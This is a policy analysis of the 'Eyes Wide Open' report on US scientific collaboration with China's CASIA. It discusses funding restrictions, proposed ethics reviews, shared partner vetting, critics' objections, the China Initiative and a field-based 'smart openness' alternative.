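| Measure | What it would stop or already stops | Status |
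|---|---|---|
| Pentagon rule on the 1286 list | Pentagon money for fundamental research involving a listed body | In force since October 2025 |
| NSF policy | NSF money for work with bodies on twelve lists; posts at those bodies, or support from them, during a grant | Planned for fiscal 2027 |
| SIRA Act | Any federal research award being used for work with a body on a US restricted list | Not passed by October 2026 |
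| SAFE Research Act | Federal science funding for researchers who work with certain bodies controlled by foreign adversaries; Pentagon funding for universities that partner with them | Proposed in 2025 |

The SAFE Research Act is closest to the stricter version of what Stoff and Tiffert proposed, because it applies to the researcher and not just the project. Under the act, a whole university could also lose its Pentagon funding over one department's partnership, which they did not propose. The U.S. Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act) governs only how researchers use the award itself. The Pentagon's approach is between the two. According to Kharon, it warns scientists that working with anyone at a listed institution may harm their eligibility for funds.

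For CASIA, the most important gap is medical research. The National Institutes of Health supported more than a third of the joint papers, and Pentagon and NSF rules don't cover its grants, though a government-wide ban would. *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes a proposed US regulation that could sharply restrict federally funded work with China. Congress could also use the annual defence bill, as it did to create the 1286 list. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October.

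These restrictions resemble what Stoff and Tiffert recommended, but there is little reason to think their report led to them. Congress created the 1286 list three years before the report was published. Stoff and Tiffert's main argument was about surveillance and human rights, while officials have mostly justified the restrictions by citing the threat from China's armed forces. This difference affects which institutions are restricted. A list based on military ties will include an aerospace university that has nothing to do with Xinjiang, and may leave out an institute that sells iris scanners to the police.

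### Ethics review

An ethics board normally asks how a project treats its human subjects. Stoff and Tiffert wanted reviewers also to ask who the partner is and what might become of the results. If the partner is in an authoritarian country and the research has surveillance uses, the project should go to review even when it involves no human subjects. Reviewers would then check three things:

- where any personal, biometric or genetic data came from, and whether the people concerned gave informed consent
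- what the researchers would do if the partner passed data or results to the state
- whether research that seems harmless in a democracy could serve abusive ends elsewhere

They would also need a check of the partner's background and the laws it has to obey. Stoff and Tiffert suggested giving this work to existing ethics boards, which they thought might be less burdensome than setting up new ones.

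Such a review might catch collaborations like the one at Yale. Sui-Lee Wee's 2019 New York Times article *China Uses DNA to Track Its People, With the Help of American Expertise* reported that the Yale geneticist Kenneth Kidd had worked with scientists from the Chinese police ministry who were developing ways to infer a person's ethnic origin from DNA. The scientists took genetic material from Uighurs and compared it with samples from other populations, some of which Kidd's laboratory had supplied. A researcher from the ministry also spent eleven months in his laboratory.

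Kidd assumed that the Uighur donors had consented. Under Stoff and Tiffert's proposal, he would have had to obtain evidence of their consent, and a reviewer would have asked why a police force wanted to tell Uighurs from other people. But this case is easier than most because the partner was openly part of the police. His partners worked at the ministry's Institute of Forensic Science, whose staff also wrote articles with CASIA on DNA software and video evidence. Reviewers would find it harder to assess a brain researcher at CASIA who doesn't work for the police but has colleagues there who do.

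It is also unclear whether the proposed test would cover all of Stoff and Tiffert's own examples. ISEE, the platform that follows pedestrians from camera to camera, would clearly need review. RefineDet might not, because it can find a person in a picture but not identify them, and the examples given for the new rule are face, iris and gait recognition and other work aimed at identifying individuals. If object detection also counts, reviewers would have to read a large share of the computer vision research done with Chinese partners.

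Some universities had parts of such a system before *Eyes Wide Open* was published. In 2019 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began an additional review of projects involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. The review covers risks to political, civil and human rights as well as to national security. Since 2020, applicants for certain grants at Stanford have had to describe the risks their work poses to society and how they would reduce them, even if the work doesn't involve human subjects. These schemes show that a university can run such reviews.

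Governments have shown more interest in protecting their own citizens' data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of large sets of Americans' genetic and biometric data to China, but it would not have protected the Uighurs whose DNA the police collected.

### Shared background checks

Few universities can investigate every partner as Stoff and Tiffert investigated CASIA, because the work requires people who read Chinese, know how the party-state works and have time to trace laboratories to their parent bodies. The report's fourth recommendation was therefore that think tanks, universities, companies, human rights groups and journalists should divide up the work and publish what they find. Stoff and Tiffert suggested that the government could help pay for it. Each university would read the findings on an institute and make its own decision, because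 Stoff and Tiffert did not want another blacklist.

The closest thing to this is SECURE, an NSF programme that gives universities information and tools for judging the risks of foreign collaboration. Congress told NSF to create such an organisation in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and in 2024 NSF committed $67 million to it over five years. The University of Washington leads the main centre, and Texas A&M University leads the data analysis, with the Hoover Institution as a partner. Texas A&M had supplied the set of 744 papers for *Eyes Wide Open*, so the programme funds two institutions that had already done this kind of work together. That experience may have helped them win the role, but it doesn't show that Congress acted because of the report.

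Stoff has since extended the report's approach from the United States to Germany. In 2023 the Center for Research Security and Integrity, a non-profit organisation he founded, published his study *Should Democracies Draw Redlines around Research Collaboration with China?* The study used publication records to examine German scientists' work with Chinese institutions, including those that serve China's armed forces.

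In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks published a similar study, *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, which examined two state-backed Chinese laboratories. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York campaign group, supported the study and announced it in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). One laboratory, Zhejiang Lab, was founded in 2017 by a provincial government, a state university and the internet company Alibaba. The other, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), works with a research institute of the police ministry. The two published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, roughly 3,000 of them with coauthors abroad, according to *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) by NTD, a broadcaster strongly critical of the Chinese government. The Human Rights Foundation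 adds that the papers acknowledge money from American, British and European public funders, including the NSF and the National Institutes of Health.

The figure of 3,000 should be treated with the same caution as Stoff and Tiffert's 744, since it includes every paper with a foreign coauthor, whatever its subject. Some examples are relevant, such as a 2024 paper with Carnegie Mellon University on tracking several moving objects at once, which is useful for automated surveillance. The US Navy's research office partly funded that paper. Another example, AlphaTracker, is a tool for studying animal behavior. Strategy Risks included it because it can tell individuals apart and track them.

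Strategy Risks also asked universities to include human rights in their background checks on partners, much as Stoff and Tiffert had four years earlier. It evidently thought too few were doing so.

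## What do critics object to, and do the objections hold?

The most direct published attack on *Eyes Wide Open* came from another Stanford scholar, Edward Mocarski, an emeritus professor of microbiology and immunology. In *Trading one authoritarian for another* (2022), an article for the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, he wrote that the proposals "should die on the vine". He is weakest on research ethics, where he mostly restates the rules that Stoff and Tiffert wanted to change. He is more convincing when he says that surveillance research is not typical of scientific work with China, and when he worries about innocent scientists.

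Stoff and Tiffert do not appear to have answered his article in print, but their interview with Barboza, published the day before it, covers some of the same points. Most other critics have objected to American policy on research with China in general, and their arguments only partly apply to the report.

### Mocarski's charges

Mocarski accuses Stoff and Tiffert of planning a "Thought Police" for science. The text doesn't support this, because the recommendations concern a scientist's partners and what they might do with the results. He also believes the Entity List would prevent scientific collaboration, but it would leave most joint papers legal. His prediction that the scheme would become an "agent of politics" has some support in the report. Stoff and Tiffert write that close scrutiny of CASIA "would send a message to the PRC" about human rights. A university that dropped a brain researcher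 for that reason would be using the researcher to put pressure on a government.

Mocarski says Stoff and Tiffert have not taken the time to understand research integrity or ethics boards, which exist to protect the people who take part in studies. But Stoff and Tiffert describe both correctly. They argue that a project with CASIA could satisfy the existing rules and still do harm, so restating the rules does not answer their argument.

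He could have made a better point about the boards. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human-subjects research, tells them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. Stoff and Tiffert want boards to consider such effects but don't discuss the conflict. A university could have a separate committee consider them, but it would then lose the administrative saving Stoff and Tiffert hoped for.

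Mocarski also thinks peer review is enough, since other scientists examine nearly all research before and after it is done. But peer reviewers judge whether a method is new and works. They have no reason to ask who else buys a coauthor's technology, and usually no way to find out. For example, the paper on the ISEE surveillance platform, coauthored by Tan Tieniu, appeared in an established engineering journal.

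Mocarski adds that if a surveillance algorithm slips past the intelligence agencies, the problem is more their competence than ethics. Stoff partly agrees. He told Barboza that the government had failed to show universities the scale of the problem. But even competent agencies could do little about a lawful, unclassified paper, so someone at the university would still have to decide whether to go ahead with it.

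His remark that the AI examples "do not apply to typical scientific collaborations" is fair. Even at CASIA, only 48 of the 744 joint papers concerned surveillance or biometrics, while 289 had funding for medical research. The objection counts heavily against the proposed funding ban, which could affect any lead scientist who works with CASIA, but very little against the proposed ethics review, which would barely affect medical research.

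Finally, Mocarski doubts that experts reviewed the report before publication. Its acknowledgements name no outside reviewers, which doesn't prove there were none, but a careful reviewer would probably have caught some of its mistakes. Stoff and Tiffert count nine articles with defence conglomerates in one place and ten in another. One of their tables also gives Nanjing University of Science and Technology the Chinese name of a military medical university, which is embarrassing because they urge universities to check Chinese names. Neither mistake affects the main findings.

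### Would vetting mean cutting ties?

Barboza told Stoff and Tiffert that many scholars thought cutting off some of China's best researchers would be a catastrophe. Murphy (2022) similarly complained that think tanks ignore the "enormous benefits" American universities get from Chinese partners.

Simon and Wagner (2025) argue in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that the United States is losing sight of important research because its scientists collaborate less with China. They wrote for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomacy and military restraint. Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. American scientists weren't simply withdrawing from international work, since between 2017 and 2024 their papers with coauthors in the European Union rose by 21% and those with Indian coauthors nearly doubled.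 China now accounts for almost 30% of the world's scientific papers, nearly twice the American share.

These figures don't show how much science was lost, because some researchers presumably found partners elsewhere. American policy also wasn't the only possible cause, since the pandemic closed China's borders for much of the period and China was trying to depend less on foreign partners.

Restricting collaboration would also hurt American research more in some fields than in others. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, cite a ranking based on papers in 145 leading journals. Chinese institutions hold all of the top ten places in chemistry, while American ones hold seven or eight of the top ten in the health and biological sciences. Much of CASIA's joint work with Americans is medical, so the argument that Americans need access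 to the world leader is weaker for that work than it would be for chemistry.

Tiffert replied to Barboza, "We're not calling for decoupling, by any means." He wanted researchers to make smarter decisions and adopt safeguards that fit their own values. In a short video, *China & the US*, Tiffert (2024) again recommended vetting partners more closely, and also said the United States should be more welcoming to foreign talent.

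The report itself is harsher. Stoff and Tiffert write that the extensive collaboration enjoyed by institutes like CASIA "must not continue", and they concede that restrictions might impede global science. They want to break with one class of institute and keep working with others, but they don't estimate the size of that class, so it's unclear how much collaboration would remain. The class could be large, because one of their reasons for distrusting CASIA is that the Chinese Academy of Sciences is an organ of the central government, and that reason would also apply to the Academy's other research centres, of which there are more than 100 in total.

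### If no partner is safe, why check?

Near the end of the report, Stoff and Tiffert write that "no safe zones exist" in which beneficial research would be certain to escape misuse. In context, the sentence is about CASIA, whose staff must hand over research and data if the party-state demands them. Barboza asked whether a Chinese institute with high ethical standards and no ties to the state or the army would be any safer. Stoff then extended the claim to the whole country, saying that the Party could take research in critical technologies from any institute, even one that had passed extensive checks.

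If that is true, background checks can't clear anyone, and it is hard to see why a university should pay for them. Tiffert answered that academics want a simple list of what they may and may not do, and should stop expecting one. He told Barboza that they should think "like investors in emerging markets who evaluate risk". Some partners are extremely risky and others less so, and the risk can change.

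This removes most of the contradiction. The state can pressure every Chinese institute, so that fact doesn't help a university choose between them. A background check covers what differs between institutes, such as police customers, military projects and shared staff. The Party could order an earthquake laboratory to help the police, but the laboratory would have little to offer them.

The comparison with investors is flawed because universities have less reason to judge risks carefully and fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Investors who misjudge a risk lose their own money and usually find out. If a university misjudges CASIA, the people harmed may be in Xinjiang, and Stoff and Tiffert themselves say that the American side cannot reliably monitor what happens to shared research. The report also doesn't say how many police contracts would be too many, or how distant a connection would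 be acceptable. Its two toughest measures, export controls and the loss of funding, are closer to the simple yes or no that Tiffert wanted academics to give up.

### What the police could read anyway

The Chinese police can use openly published work such as RefineDet no matter who wrote it, so a joint project helps them only if it adds something to the paper.

Collaboration most plausibly adds skill to what people can learn from published papers. People who work together learn which approaches failed and how to make a method run reliably, details that papers often omit. CASIA says it receives more than 700 foreign scientific visitors a year. It also hosts a joint laboratory with French, Dutch and Belgian institutions. According to Stoff and Tiffert, the laboratory's Chinese director was also a deputy director of the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition and an expert on emotion recognition.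 People probably gain more skill from visits and shared laboratories than from a single paper, but Stoff and Tiffert don't examine what anyone learned from them.

Partners may also share data and materials. In the Yale case, the police ministry's scientists gained DNA samples and time in Kenneth Kidd's laboratory, neither of which they could have got from his papers. In AI, the data often comes from the Chinese side. Tiffert told Barboza that Chinese partners attract foreigners with "tremendous datasets", and he wondered whether Americans were outsourcing research that would be unethical at home. That is a good question about consent, but such data doesn't give the Chinese side anything it didn't already have.

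Early access probably matters less. A coauthor sees the results before the public does, but computer scientists commonly post early versions of their papers. The paper on recognising faces in video appeared online in 2015 and in a journal in 2018. Prestige is harder to assess. Well-known foreign coauthors could help CASIA attract students and money, just as much with a paper on brain mapping as with one on face recognition.

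People who defend collaboration can't rely too heavily on the argument that the results are published anyway. If papers contained everything of value, Americans could read the Chinese ones and would lose little by ending joint work. But Simon and Wagner argue that contact lets Americans see advances they would otherwise miss. They are probably right, but then CASIA must learn something from the contact too. Open publication is a good reason to doubt that stopping one joint paper would hinder the police, but it doesn't show that years of visits, training and shared samples are harmless.

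### The China Initiative

The timing of the report helps explain Mocarski's anger. In November 2018 the US Justice Department had launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China, which came to include academics. Federal funding agencies and some universities became stricter in enforcing their rules on disclosing foreign ties, according to The New York Times' *As U.S. Hunts for Chinese Spies University Scientists Warn of Backlash* (2021). At Stanford, 177 faculty members endorsed a letter asking the attorney general to end the programme, two of the letter's organisers wrote in The Stanford Review's *Stanford Professors Respond to the Review on DOJ's China Initiative*.

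The programme was still running when *Eyes Wide Open* came out, and the Justice Department ended it in 2022. Only a quarter of its prosecutions led to a conviction, according to the Hoover Institution's account of a panel it held in November 2024.

Scientists of Chinese descent had reason to be afraid even before 2018. In May 2015 armed agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist, at his home. They accused him of sharing a company's technology with China, but the emails in question were about his own research, and prosecutors dropped the charges after four months. The Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *Panel Warns of Impacts of Counter-Espionage Surveillance on US-Chinese Scientific Collaboration* describes a Columbia University event in December 2021 where Xi told his story.

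At the same event, the head of Columbia's Asian faculty association presented a survey of its academics. Among those of Chinese origin, 48.8% said they did not feel safe and 21.4% said they did. The Committee of 100 (2021), a Chinese American organisation, surveyed American research universities with the University of Arizona. Half of the Chinese and Chinese American scientists said they felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance. Worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares could be lower. The surveys also measure fear, which may not change how people work.

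There is less evidence on output. Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the 2024 panel that the law-enforcement approach had cut the productivity of scientists in the United States by up to 11%. The Hoover Institution's account omits which scientists he meant and how he measured productivity, and "up to" suggests that other estimates were lower. A convincing study would compare the output of scientists who had partners in China with that of similar scientists who had partners elsewhere, before and after 2018. The national figures on joint papers allow only a crude version of that comparison. They are consistent with investigations having deterred people, but they can't be used to separate that effect from the pandemic's.

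Stoff and Tiffert wanted scientists to check a partner before starting work, and did not propose prosecutions. Mocarski conflates such a check with an FBI investigation afterwards, but the two are very different.

His worry still has some basis. Scientists who grew up in China are more likely to have colleagues there, so a funding ban would affect them more even if officials applied it fairly. The report condemns racial profiling by the Chinese police but offers no safeguard against profiling in America. Tiffert and Diamond (2024) later listed non-discrimination among their first principles in *Understanding Research Security & Integrity Risks Concerning the PRC*. At the 2024 panel, Tiffert said that "unfortunate choices" had caused pain and mistrust, and that there was "a lot of trust to earn back".

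### Sorting by field instead of partner

Wagner and Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, propose a different way to manage the risk, which they call "smart openness". They would sort research fields into three colours according to the kind of harm that might result, how likely it is and how serious it would be. A field is green if all three are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or the consequences could be catastrophic.

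Panels of scientists would assign the colours, with government officials present only as advisers and observers. An independent body could keep a register of yellow projects, under rules that stop anyone from using it for law enforcement. CASIA's main subjects would fall into these groups:

| Research | Proposed colour | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Basic neuroscience | Green | Open to partners from any country |
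| Applied neuroscience, such as brain-computer interfaces | Yellow | Registered work with allies only |
| Data analysis with surveillance uses | Yellow | A check of the partner, the use and the data in each case |
| AI and machine learning | Red for now | Closed to foreign partners until experts divide up the field |

This draft is stricter on AI than *Eyes Wide Open*. It would rule out work like the RefineDet paper with any Chinese partner, however harmless. Wagner and Simon expect to relax it, but they haven't settled where computer vision belongs. They suggest yellow in one place but elsewhere group it with autonomous targeting as a high-consequence technology. Limiting much of the yellow category to allies also seems inconsistent with their advice to seek out Chinese partners in fields where China leads. They call the scheme a working hypothesis and compiled the full table of fields with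 help from the AI model Claude.

The US and Chinese governments already sort research by field to some extent. The science agreement they renewed in December 2024 covers only basic science and leaves out security-sensitive areas, according to UC San Diego's *Being Tough on China Is Bad for Science*.

The approaches differ most clearly on brain mapping. The Quincy scheme would probably rate it green, and nobody would ask about the partner. Stoff and Tiffert would consider the same project risky at CASIA because of the shared staff. Which approach is better depends on whether results from brain research are actually used for state repression. In his 2024 video, Tiffert said that some Chinese AI experts apply technologies from their brain research in this way, but he named no one. Without a documented case, there is little reason to treat all brain mapping with CASIA as dangerous.

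The Quincy scheme has a more serious gap. Wagner and Simon's examples of harm are military gains for a rival, economic loss, the erosion of America's technological lead and damage to intelligence. They don't mention harm to people under Chinese police surveillance. Adding human rights to the list would help, but the scheme would still give a whole field one colour, whether the research partner is a hospital or a police institute.

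A university could combine the two methods by using the research field to decide which partners to investigate, as the scheme already does for data analysis. It would then focus on projects like the 48 surveillance papers and skip most of the medical ones.

### The unnamed universities

Stoff and Tiffert counted 224 American institutions on the joint papers but did not publish a list of them. Tiffert told Barboza that the names would become a distraction, because the aim was to change practices, not to fault particular institutions. His concern has some merit, since many of the papers were medical and readers would probably have taken any list as an accusation. While the China Initiative was running, a list might also have drawn investigators to individual scientists, although Tiffert didn't give that as a reason.

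Leaving out the universities' names makes it harder to hold them to account. Students and journalists don't know which ones to question, and a university that wants to review its own work has to find the papers itself. The omission also does little to hide the universities. Stoff and Tiffert give the titles of the four papers they discuss, so a reader can look up the American authors, and anyone with access to the Dimensions database can repeat the search. The report protects companies less, and its summary names GE, Dell, IBM and Microsoft among CASIA's foreign collaborators.

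Strategy Risks made the opposite choice in its 2025 study of two other Chinese laboratories, naming Western universities including Oxford and University College London. The general press covered the accusations, for example in The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). The organisations named had not answered reporters' questions when NTD published its article.

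Stoff and Tiffert could have named only the institutions on the 48 surveillance papers. That would have left out the brain researchers and hospitals, and readers could have asked the remaining universities what they knew about CASIA.
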